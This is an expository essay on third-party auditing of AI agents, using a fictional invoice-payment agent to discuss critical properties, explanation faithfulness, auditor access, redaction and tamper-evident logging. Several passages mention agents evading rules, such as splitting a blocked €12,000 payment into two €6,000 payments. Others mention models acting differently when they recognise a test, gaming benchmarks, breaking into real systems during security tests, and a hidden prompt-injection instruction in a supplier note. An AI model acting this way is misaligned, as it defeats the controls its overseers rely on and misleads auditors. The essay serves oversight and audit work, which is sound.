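# Third-Party Auditing of Agentic AI Systems: Verifying Critical Properties and Judging Explanations

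## What an audit of an AI agent examines

In a third-party audit of an AI agent, a body separate from both the agent's developer and its customer systematically examines the agent against stated criteria and gives evidence for its conclusions. Buyers, insurers and regulators want such audits for much the same reason that investors want audited accounts, which is that the company holding the relevant facts has an interest in how they look. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more of those facts has limited value, because many safety-relevant details are confidential for good reasons and interpreting them takes expertise.

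### The agent and its trace

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools and taking actions, with limited human supervision. A tool is any outside system the agent can use, such as a database, a mailbox or a payment service. Most current agents are built around a large language model. The surrounding software, called scaffolding, supplies prompts, stores memories and executes tool calls. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency when its instructions say less about how to do the job, its behaviour is more directed at a goal, it affects the world more directly, and it can work over a longer period. An image classifier has little agency because it outputs a label that a person or another program then uses.

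A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages, share resources or hand each other tasks. Papers differ on what "agentic system" means. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for groups of agents, while Chan and colleagues also use it for a single agent.

A fictional manufacturer buys an agent from a software firm to handle its 10,000 supplier invoices a month. For each invoice, the agent looks up the purchase order (what the company ordered) and the goods receipt (what the warehouse signed for) and compares the three documents, a check accountants call three-way matching. If they match, the agent pays the invoice. If they don't, it flags an exception and pays nothing. Either way, it writes a short explanation for a finance clerk, who can release a flagged invoice or query a payment. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with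 What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) analyse a similar agent, which matches the same three documents and raises exceptions without a person approving each step, and rate it high on all four dimensions of agency.

Everything the agent does with one invoice is a run, and the trace is the ordered record of that run: its inputs, messages, tool calls, results and outputs. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write a run as a sequence

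τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

where s_t is the agent's internal state at step t, a_t the action it takes and o_t the observation that comes back. For an invoice, a₀ might be a query to the purchase-order database and o₀ the order that the database returns; some steps later, one of the actions is the call that moves money. A trace usually holds the actions and observations and much less of the internal state. It can therefore show what the agent did without settling why.

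### Two questions that come apart

Auditors have to determine whether the system has the properties that safety depends on, and whether the people who rely on it can understand and check what it does.

A critical property is a statement about a system's behaviour whose violation could cause serious harm. For the invoice agent, one such property is that no payment goes out unless a purchase order and a goods receipt agree with the invoice on supplier, items, quantity and price. Another is that the company pays for each delivery at most once. These properties are demanding because they must hold on every run. An agent that correctly handles 99.9 percent of 10,000 invoices a month still breaks the second rule ten times a month if its mistakes are double payments.

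Sometimes the records don't show whether an agent followed a rule. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible outcomes when a rule is checked against a record: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the record is not sufficient to decide. For example, if the manufacturer requires a manager's approval above €10,000 but the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't determine from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many other entries it contains.

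An explanation is faithful if it matches what caused the agent's action. It is adequate if it is faithful and also lets a given person do a given task, such as catching an error or contesting a decision. For example, a complete log of sixty tool calls may be faithful but inadequate for a clerk who has other cases waiting and no time to read it.

The idea that an explanation identifies causes is old. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) adopts a definition of explanation as "an assignment of causal responsibility" and adds, following the computer scientist Tim Miller, that explaining is a social process in which the recipient judges whether the explanation suffices. An auditor should be wary of relying on the recipient's judgment alone. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which domain experts based their trust on how well an explanation fitted what they already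 knew. An experienced clerk may accept a false explanation for a late delivery because it resembles the causes of earlier delays.

People's performance on a real task is a better guide to an explanation's quality than their satisfaction with it. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls for testing whether explanations improve operators' decisions, because seeing an agent's reasoning is different from understanding it. Zhu and colleagues go further and would judge explanations by whether they help people predict, prevent and diagnose failures, instead of by how accurately they represent the model. That goes too far for an audit, because a false explanation can happen to help on the test cases and then mislead on the next one. The definition of adequacy used here therefore still requires explanations to be faithful to the model.

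An agent could satisfy a critical property and still give false explanations. Suppose a fixed program inside the payment service refuses any payment that lacks a match, whatever the agent requests, so the matching property holds. Suppose also that the agent flags 400 invoices in May and, for 150 of them, tells the clerk that the quantity exceeds the goods receipt, when it actually flagged them because the supplier's name was spelled differently in two databases. The clerk calls the warehouse, learns that the goods are all there, and still doesn't know what to fix, while the supplier waits for its money.

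An agent can also explain a payment accurately when the property fails. Suppose a supplier sends invoice 4471 and, a week later, sends the same bill numbered 4471-A. The agent pays both. For the second, it writes that the order and receipt match and that no earlier payment carries the number 4471-A. This explanation is true and gives the actual cause of the payment, and a clerk who reads it will spot the problem. But the company has paid twice for one delivery, so the property fails. Having clerks read every explanation can't make up for this failure, because at two minutes each, 10,000 invoices would take 333 hours a month. That is the work of about two full-time clerks, which the manufacturer bought the agent to save.

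### Audits, evaluations, red teams and certificates

People use the word "audit" for several activities that answer narrower questions. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming a specific claim, "evaluation" for measuring or characterising a property of a system or of the organisation behind it, and "assessment" for either or both. An audit is an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets applicable standards. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) also includes independence in its definition.

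An evaluation only measures performance. For example, it might run 500 old invoices through the invoice agent and report that the agent handled 485 correctly. In a red-team exercise, people or other AI systems try to break the agent, for instance by giving it a supplier's note with a hidden instruction to suppress an exception. One successful attack proves that the agent has a weakness, but a failure to break it in a week proves little, because the team may have lacked skill or time. Certification is a certifying body's decision to declare that a particular version of the agent meets a particular standard.

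Such a decision should rest on an audit, which uses evaluations and red-team results as evidence. Adversarial probing is the fifth of seven steps in Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol. Before that step, the auditor lists the agent's tools and permissions, works out who controls and pays whom, checks which components the auditor and agent share, and establishes where each record came from. For the invoice agent, the auditor would check whether the 500 test invoices resemble the real 10,000, whether the tested version is the one that now pays suppliers, and whether the payment log agrees with the bank statement. The report can then include an assurance level, a label for how much a reader may trust the conclusion given the audit's scope, access and methods.

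Who conducts the audit also matters. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself, as when the software firm audits its own agent. In a second-party audit, a customer examines its supplier; here the manufacturer would inspect the agent before signing the contract. A third-party audit is conducted by someone other than these two. The software firm wants the sale, and the manufacturer, once it has bought the agent, may prefer not to learn that the agent pays some suppliers late. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders have little trust in internal audits, partly because organisations conduct them so differently and partly because they rarely share the results externally.

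A third-party auditor may not be fully independent, since the developer may choose and pay them, so Ghanem and Al-Bander grade independence instead of treating it as present or absent. An audit's credibility can also depend on something the auditor has little control over. Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a company building on someone else's frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model too.

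### Why agents are harder to audit than classifiers

A fixed classifier that reads the three documents and outputs "match" or "mismatch" always gives the same output for the same input. An auditor can therefore run it on labelled examples, count the errors, and repeat the test next year with the same result. Ghanem and Al-Bander think a conventional model audit is enough for a classifier that only scores cases for a human to decide. Little of this testing procedure applies to the agent, which may not even do the same thing twice when it gets the same invoice.

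Chan and colleagues observe that two instances of the same underlying system can have different tools and prompts, and that tests before deployment miss whatever users and deployers connect later. The auditor therefore has to examine the whole configuration, including the model, prompts, tools and permissions. Tools also expose the agent to text that other people wrote. A hostile delivery note can at worst make the classifier mislabel an invoice, but an agent may follow the note's instructions in every system it can access.

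An agent's memory makes its behaviour depend on its history. Suppose the clerk accepts a partial delivery from one supplier in June, and the agent stores a note that short receipts from this supplier are fine. In August, relying on that note, the agent pays for goods that never came. An auditor who tests a fresh copy with an empty memory will not find this problem. Zhu and colleagues argue that existing interpretability tools will not help much either, because they do not show which memories an agent wrote, retrieved or ignored.

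An early error in a run can also cause later ones. In Zhu and colleagues' illustration, a misperception at step t constrains the reasoning at t+2, influences the choice of tool at t+4 and causes a visible failure only at t+7. Even if each step in a 20-step run is right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of a run with no wrong step is only 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. About 1,800 of the month's 10,000 runs would then contain at least one wrong step. A classifier with the same accuracy would make about 100 errors in 10,000 cases. Many of the agent's errors will be harmless, or the agent will correct them later in the run, and the auditor has to find out how many.

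Chaduvula and colleagues tested whether explanation methods built for classifiers also work for agents. On a classification task, attribution methods, which score how much each input feature contributed to an output, gave stable rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.86. On two agent benchmarks, the same methods could show which kinds of behaviour were associated with success across many runs, but could not reliably find what had gone wrong in a particular run. Checking each trace against a list of behavioural rules worked better, and showed that inconsistent tracking of the task's state was 2.7 times as prevalent in failed runs as in successful ones. A language model applied the rules without being told which runs had succeeded, and the figure depends on how accurately it did so.

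An agent can change after an audit, for example when the developer swaps the model or the manufacturer adds a tool. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to state explicit conditions and to expire when those conditions no longer hold. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar view from a three-day workshop with thirty experts. It concludes that one-time certification is insufficient for agents and that techniques for auditing them continuously at scale are at a very early stage. This is expert judgement, not measurement, but it is hard to see how certifying one configuration of an agent could provide assurance about a later one.

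According to the same workshop report, agents may behave differently when chained to other agents than when tested alone and, in the worst case, may change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Suppose a second agent at the manufacturer maintains the supplier records and accepts a forged email with new bank details. The invoice agent then matches three genuine documents and pays the thief. Its trace contains no mistake, and an auditor who tested it alone would have passed it.

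### What published audits look like

Aerospace has long used system integration audits to find faults that arise where parts meet. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, August 2026) is a scoping review that looked for an equivalent in AI. A scoping review maps what a literature contains and does not pool results into one estimate. The team searched six databases in November 2024 for documents on auditing AI or algorithms and added 77 from its own collection, which gave it 4,259 to screen. Reviewers voted on titles and abstracts and discussed every disagreement; on the first 50 documents, they agreed 82 percent of the time. They kept 58 documents that proposed, conducted or reviewed an audit and looked beyond the model to how its surroundings fit together.

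Those surroundings took three forms, and the invoice agent has all three. Components interact within one system, as when scanning software passes an invoice to the language model. A system interacts with its environment, as when the clerk works through the exceptions. One AI system interacts with another, as when the software firm builds its agent on someone else's model.

From aerospace practice Davis and colleagues take three conditions for an audit:

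- The auditors are independent and external.
- The process is systematic and traceable, and follows a standard or certification framework.
- The evidence comes from the same level as the fault, so that system-level faults get system-level tests.

The review excluded documents about the model alone, so it was almost certain to find system-level evidence. Even so, some of the included documents evaluated only a model but described it as a system. For example, one audit of melanoma classifiers reported only model metrics such as sensitivity.

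The literature did badly on the other conditions. Most published audits lack an external, independent auditor, and nearly three quarters of the documents take an internal approach. Only 44.8 percent use the term "auditor" directly, usually without saying what position or qualifications the auditor should have. About two thirds divide the work among several roles, and since insiders fill most of those roles, the auditors are in effect auditing themselves. Fewer than 5 percent refer to an established standard or certification. Together, the documents offer more than 28 approaches to assessing 33 qualities.

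The search behind these figures ended in November 2024, before much of the current work on agents, and general-purpose, generative and multimodal systems together made up only 29.3 percent of the corpus. Two thirds of the documents propose an audit method rather than apply an existing one. Academic databases miss much of what industry does. The review deliberately included anything presented as an audit, so it is good evidence that researchers use the word loosely but much weaker evidence of how often companies bring in outside auditors.

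Limited access may explain much of the shortage. Davis and colleagues suggest that developers and managers play such a large role in these audits because they already have the data, the model parameters and the authority to inspect them. Only about a quarter of the documents discuss involving outside vendors, who help with the audit trail but do not lead the audit.

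## What the auditor can see and whether the records can be trusted

An outside auditor sees only what the developer or customer agrees to show. The same party has usually kept the records, so a company that wants a good report has had the chance to alter them first.

### What each kind of access allows

An auditor who can use only the public product sees what an ordinary customer sees. For the invoice agent, that means uploading test invoices, seeing which ones the agent pays and reading its explanations. A double payment found this way is a real fault, but the auditor can't tell which model or prompt produced it, or whether the software firm changed either one overnight.

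A programming interface (API) lets the auditor's own software call the model directly, choose the version and settings, and send the same invoice a thousand times to estimate how often an error happens. But an API usually gives access only to the model itself, so the auditor learns little about the invoice agent unless they have rebuilt its whole configuration.

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Developers often show users only a summary, so evaluators ask for the raw text. If the invoice agent writes that a supplier looks like a test account and that it should flag everything, the auditor learns that good test results may not carry over to real suppliers. Reasoning that shows no sign of a problem is weaker evidence, because a model can leave out what influenced its action. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, therefore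 plans in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) to examine whether reasoning relevant to subverting human control would be detectable.

A model's internals are its weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the values it computes while processing an input). An auditor with access to the internals can search systematically for inputs that cause a failure, while a tester with only API access mostly has to guess. The auditor can also retrain a copy of the model to see whether a suppressed behaviour returns, and can confirm that the weights being tested are the ones in production.

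Training records include the data, the rules for rewarding the model, and transcripts of tests during development. They help an auditor decide what a good score means. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. If the software firm had trained the invoice agent on the same 500 old invoices it later used as a test, a high score would be almost no evidence of how the agent would handle next month's invoices, and the auditor could discover the overlap only from the training records.

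Staff can tell an auditor about things nobody wrote down, such as an abandoned test or a known fault that a manager chose not to fix. But staff can be wrong, and companies can misread what they say. In its February 2026 Risk Report, the AI developer Anthropic used an internal survey about model use to argue that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed that argument in May and thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. It also noticed that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release and judged the report's own evidence inadequate. Interviews and surveys are probably most useful for telling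 an auditor which records to ask for.

### How access has widened

In 2024, researchers argued that black-box access, in which an auditor supplies inputs and sees only outputs, is insufficient for rigorous audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander build on that argument. Testing covers the inputs the auditor thought to try, so even a long test can miss a fault with a rare trigger. Two models can also give the same answers for different reasons, then give different answers on a new case. Access to a model's internals lets the auditor search for such faults more effectively, and documents about its training help the auditor guess where to look.

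Some developers have since given auditors much more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. These models are especially relevant because the developers' staff may use them as agents long before the public does.

Access still varies widely between reviews, even when the same two organisations are involved. When METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's September release, it had API access with visible reasoning for ten business days. METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from a single internal document for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings"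 section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. For the earlier Risk Report, METR saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

In November, METR published a much deeper study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

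While that work was under way, Anthropic announced a broader arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It would give a METR team "employee-like access", with the aim of closing the gap between what evaluators and a company understand about the company's systems. According to Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood" with Employee-Level Access*, the team has six members. They get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compares the team to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, which is generous because a bank can't decide whether to admit its examiners.

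OpenAI followed a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study models during training, evaluation and internal use, with access limited to an agreed scope. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gives more detail about its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It gets six weeks of access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal, together with raw chains of thought, selected alignment evaluations, many transcripts and safety documents. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member involved and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions.

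OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but these pilots give less. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's commitment.

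The practical difference is who chooses the evidence. An employee who hears about a strange result can look at it the same day. An assessor with a fixed scope has to know that the result exists, ask for it, and wait for the company under assessment to answer.

### Who controls the published text

An evaluator may see a great deal but be allowed to publish very little of it. METR needed OpenAI's approval for the text of its 2026 review of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's powers over METR's work have ranged from a full veto to a short list of permitted redactions.

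| Work | Company's power over the text | Use of that power |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft | METR signed off on the final version |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on the Risk Report, October | Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part | No redactions; minor changes to wording and method after feedback |
| METR's assessment inside Anthropic, November | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
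| METR's six staff with employee-like access, announced in October | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories set in advance | Depends on future reports |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; no published results on internal-only models | Depends on the final report |

A company's veto over publication matters even when the company doesn't use it, because an evaluator who expects another invitation may soften a draft before the company reads it. Readers also see only the reviews that weren't vetoed, and they can't tell how many were unless evaluators are allowed to disclose a veto. Jurkovic and colleagues say that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's publication review, which is reassuring but covers only one review.

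The stated terms of the November assessment included no such veto, but Anthropic redacted much more text from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on a private version of that report under the same terms. In it, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the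 company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic described the November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." More generally, it says that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. These are serious reasons. A study of how a company speeds up its research is bound to contain information that could help a rival do the same, which could add to the risk the study was meant to measure.

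The redactions make METR's conclusions harder for readers to challenge. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore get the estimate and the range without most of the material they would need to argue for a different one. METR could catch Anthropic's miscounted survey answer in May because it had the survey, but outsiders don't have the access they would need to check METR's reading of the November evidence in the same way.

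Readers of a company's accounts seldom see the ledgers either, and they accept the auditor's opinion because the rules for reading a ledger are settled. Cotra objects that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make structured claims that someone could cleanly verify. Cotra argues that opaque judgement can't produce safety standards. I expect readers to lose less when the report covers an ordinary commercial agent. If the software firm blacks out the suppliers' names in a report on the invoice agent, readers can still judge whether three documents matched, though they can't judge much if it blacks out the number of double payments.

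The terms for METR's six staff deal with part of this. Syzov reports that the permitted redactions include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee has some authority over the company, but the public still has to take its word for what the evidence shows.

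### Who could have altered a record

Even if the software firm gives the auditor everything, including the model's weights, the code and two years of logs, the auditor still has to ask whether someone edited the logs. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat this question separately from access and grade evidence from 0 to 3 by the strongest adversary it can withstand. This grade is one part of their scale for an audit's independence.

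Grade 0 is the agent's own account. When asked why it paid invoice 4471-A, the agent may reply that it searched for earlier payments to the same supplier. It could say this without having searched. The agent can falsify this evidence, and so can anyone who handles the text afterwards.

Grade 1 covers logs that the provider controls. A separate program records each tool call as it happens, and the agent has no permission to change the entries. The auditor can now check whether the search took place. The provider, the hosting company, or an employee with database access could still falsify the log. If the software firm discovers twelve double payments a week before the audit, it can delete the twelve entries that record them. Weights and code that a company hands over without further proof of origin have the same weakness, however much access the auditor has.

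Grade 2 makes later changes detectable, using a hash function. Such a function, H, turns any piece of data into a short string called a digest. The same data always gives the same digest, and with a good hash function nobody has a practical way to find different data that gives it too. In a hash chain, each digest covers one record and the digest before it:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is record i, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. If someone changes the amount in record 40, h₄₀ changes. h₄₁ depends on h₄₀, so it changes too, as does every later digest. An auditor who recomputes the chain will find that the new digests don't match the stored ones.

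If the software firm controls the whole log, it can get around this by altering record 40, recomputing every digest from there to the end, and presenting a consistent new chain. To prevent this, an outside witness has to keep a copy of the latest digest, which the firm might send at midnight each day. The firm can't change the witness's copy, so a rewritten chain won't match it.

Checking one record in a long chain is slow, because the auditor has to recompute the digests that follow it. A Merkle tree is quicker. It hashes the records separately, then hashes the digests in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until only one digest, the root, remains. With four records, the calculation is:

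a = H(r₁), b = H(r₂), c = H(r₃), d = H(r₄)

root = H( H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d) )

To check r₃, the auditor needs only d and H(a ‖ b) from the firm. The auditor hashes r₃ to get c, combines c with d, combines the result with H(a ‖ b), and checks that this matches the root the witness holds. Doubling the log adds only one digest to the check, so 14 digests are enough for 10,000 records (2¹⁴ is 16,384). Public logs of website security certificates already work this way.

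Digital signatures help with a different problem, showing who issued a record. Nian and colleagues rank signed records highest on their own scale for log integrity, above hash chains, append-only logs and logs with no protection. A signature's value depends largely on who holds the signing key. If the software firm holds it, the firm can sign an altered log as easily as a true one. The bank's signature on its payment confirmation is more useful to the auditor because the firm can't forge it. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want grade 2 logs to combine outside witnesses with signed tool calls.

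Even then, the provider can falsify a record before committing to it. If the agent pays twice at 10 a.m. and the provider deletes the entry at 3 p.m., the midnight digest will cover the false log and protect it from then on. A witness who colludes with the provider could also replace the stored digest.

Grade 3 is meant to stop fabrication at the start. The recording program runs inside a protected area of a processor, called a trusted execution environment, which keeps the program's memory out of reach of the machine's owner. When the program loads, the chip computes its digest and signs it with a key built into the hardware, a step called attestation. The auditor compares the signed digest with the digest of the code they reviewed. If the two match, the auditor knows that the reviewed program is running, and that program can then sign each record with a key that never leaves the protected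 area.

To falsify such a record, the software firm would have to break into the chip or get help from its manufacturer. Ghanem and Al-Bander state that their scheme assumes sound hardware, an honest witness and no secret collusion. The recording program may also have a bug, which attestation will not correct. If a supplier submits a forged delivery note, the system will hold a genuine record of a false document, which cryptography cannot fix. When an agent calls a model on another company's servers, the record can show what text came back but not which model wrote it. Verifiable inference, which would supply proof of the model's computation, may eventually solve this problem.

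### What an intact record can leave out

A record can be authentic and still cover only part of what happened. Suppose the auditor asks for May's payment log, but the export program stops at its file size limit and leaves out everything after May 24. Every entry in the file is true and every digest matches. The auditor finds no double payments and reports none for May, although the agent made three in the last week of the month.

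Ghanem and Al-Bander cite measurements of the same fault from a company that provides verification infrastructure. The company kept a register of 3,413 public web addresses and had observed them 4,734 times in all. It had to exclude 82 addresses because its instrument might have read only part of the content. For 74 of those, the reading was exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the instrument's limit. The other eight were compressed files that the instrument cut off at the limit and that expanded past it when unpacked. The digest of a truncated reading is a correct digest of the part that was read, so signing it or producing it inside attested hardware would not have helped.

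Comparing file lengths can also miss changes. Of 298 pages whose digests changed between observations, 294 had the same number of bytes. These figures come from one company's register of web pages, so they don't measure how often agent logs are incomplete, but they show that the problem occurs in systems built specifically for verification.

The proposed remedy is to attach a declaration of scope to every record that supports an important conclusion. The declaration states whether the observation finished, what population the record came from, and what the record-keeper excluded and why. For the May log, it would state that the export did not finish, that the population was all the agent's payments in May, and that the record-keeper excluded test invoices. If a record has no declared scope, Ghanem and Al-Bander allow an auditor to draw conclusions only about what was directly observed, even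 when the record's integrity grade is 3. They keep scope out of the grade because a log's completeness does not determine whether it is genuine. For the invoice agent, the auditor can test the declaration against the bank statement, which lists payments whether or not the agent logged them.

Deciding which records to search is often the hard part. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had put them online. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have got online, and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it discovered that the automated search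 for relevant transcripts had missed a set, which contained a fourth incident.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The fourth incident was discovered because the files were being prepared for an outsider. Nobody had tampered with the records, and even a perfect Merkle tree over the original 141,000 transcripts would not have made that incident easier to find. The wider search still depends on the first scan detecting signs of internet access and on Claude correctly judging transcripts of Claude models, so an auditor would want to sample the transcripts that each stage rejected.

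### Whether agents keep records an auditor can use

Nian and colleagues set out five things that an agent's records must allow an auditor to establish:

- what the agent did, with enough detail to reconstruct each action
- the context of the action, including retries, approvals and handovers
- whether the action complied with a stated rule
- which person or component was responsible
- whether the evidence is trustworthy

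The second item is easy to overlook. If the invoice agent tries to pay €12,000, is blocked because the amount needs a manager's approval, and then makes two payments of €6,000, a log of successful payments shows two ordinary transactions. When the log also includes the blocked attempt, the agent very much appears to have evaded the rule. Missing entries are also ambiguous. If no approval is recorded, the approval step may never have happened, or the program may have failed to record it. Nian and colleagues suggest that distinguishing these cases may require explicit markers at the start and end of each phase, and they regard the measurement as an open problem.

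They report 617 security findings across six prominent open-source projects, describe their measurements as lower bounds, and conclude that even basic security prerequisites for auditability are widely unmet. A count of security findings doesn't measure how many audits would fail, and six open-source projects don't represent all commercial agents. But an attacker who can take over an agent may well be able to reach its logs. Of the existing approaches the team surveyed, only two offered any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

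Delay seems a poor excuse for this. Nian and colleagues tested a system that checks each action before execution and records it in a tamper-evident log, and found a median overhead of 8.3 milliseconds. If every action in a 20-step invoice run added that much, the run would take about 0.17 seconds longer, or less than half an hour a month in total for 10,000 monthly invoices. Someone still has to write the rules, store the records and pay for an outside witness, which is likely to cost more than the delay.

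In controlled experiments, Nian and colleagues recovered part of the information needed to assign responsibility without conventional logs. For the invoice agent, an auditor might similarly piece together a payment from the bank statement, emails and the payment service's records. That could identify which agent sent the money but leave open whether a manager had approved it. Recovery methods depend on surviving evidence, so they can't restore an approval record if nobody recorded the approval.

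It is therefore better to find the gaps before the agent starts work. Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card, a short disclosure for agent systems similar to the model cards developers publish for AI models. A card for the invoice agent could show the manufacturer whether the log keeps blocked payments and approvals, who can edit it, and whether anyone outside the software firm holds the digests. The manufacturer could then ask for a missing approval field before signing the contract, while it is still easy to add.

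## Stating critical properties and proving that they hold

An auditor with a complete and authentic log can check whether the invoice agent broke a rule last month. To show that the agent can't break the rule next month, the auditor needs a proof, which requires a rule precise enough for a computer to check.

### From a hazard to a formula

Suppose the manufacturer's main worry is that the agent will pay a fraudulent invoice. No program can check for that directly, because no database field marks an invoice as fraudulent. The auditor has to state the property in terms of conditions that the company's systems record.

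We can find the property by working backwards from the harm. Money leaves the company only when the agent calls the payment service, so the property should restrict that call. A fraudster could bill for goods that nobody ordered or that never arrived, raise the price, or put their own bank account on a real supplier's invoice. Three-way matching stops all of these except the switched bank account, which an employee can catch by phoning the supplier. Let match(i) be true when the three documents for invoice i agree and an employee has confirmed the account. The property is that the agent pays invoice i only if match(i) is true at the time of payment.

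This property is narrower than the hazard. Even when every condition is met, a warehouse worker can help a supplier defraud the company by signing for goods that never arrived. The auditor should record that gap next to the property, because a proof will cover only the property.

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Three of them are enough here:

- G p means that p is true at every step of a run.
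- F p means that p is true now or at some later step.
- X p means that p is true at the next step.

With → for "if … then" and ∨ for "or", two properties of the invoice agent are:

G( pay(i) → match(i) )

G( receive(i) → F( pay(i) ∨ flag(i) ) )

The payment formula means that whenever the agent pays an invoice, the invoice meets the conditions. The handling formula means that whenever an invoice arrives, the agent eventually pays it or flags it for a clerk. The first is a safety property, which means that something bad never happens, and the second is a liveness property, which means that something good eventually happens. The manufacturer needs both, because an agent that does nothing satisfies the payment formula, and an agent that pays every invoice on arrival satisfies the handling formula.

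One bad payment in the log permanently disproves the safety property, but an unfinished log can't disprove the liveness property, because the agent might still deal with the invoice later. Auditors can turn the handling rule into a safety property by adding a deadline, such as five working days. The log will then show a breach if an invoice is still unhandled on the sixth.

Many papers use a branching version of the logic, which also covers the different ways a run could continue. A means "on every possible run from here" and E means "on at least one". AG p means that p holds at every step of every run, AF p means that every run reaches a step where p holds, and EF p means that at least one run reaches such a step.

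### Thirty properties for agents that delegate

Auditors can start from the 30 properties in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025), which cover systems where one agent delegates tasks to others. Such systems often use one protocol for calling tools and another for delegating to agents, and researchers had mostly analysed the two separately. But a task can fail in the handoff between them, for instance when a specialist agent accepts a job and then passes badly formatted data to the tool that carries it out.

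The framework models a host agent and the lifecycle of a task. The host agent takes the user's request, splits it into sub-tasks, works out how they depend on each other, sends them to tools or other agents, and combines the results. The lifecycle model follows a single sub-task through eleven states, such as READY, IN PROGRESS, FAILED and COMPLETED. Allegrini and colleagues state 16 properties for the host agent and 14 for the lifecycle. Most are liveness or safety properties. A completeness property requires every request to lead to a plan or a clarifying question, and two fairness properties require that no call to an agent or tool stays pending forever. A few others cover which states the system can reach and which transitions between states are allowed.

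One safety property of the host agent, slightly simplified, is:

AG( invoke(e) → VM(e) )

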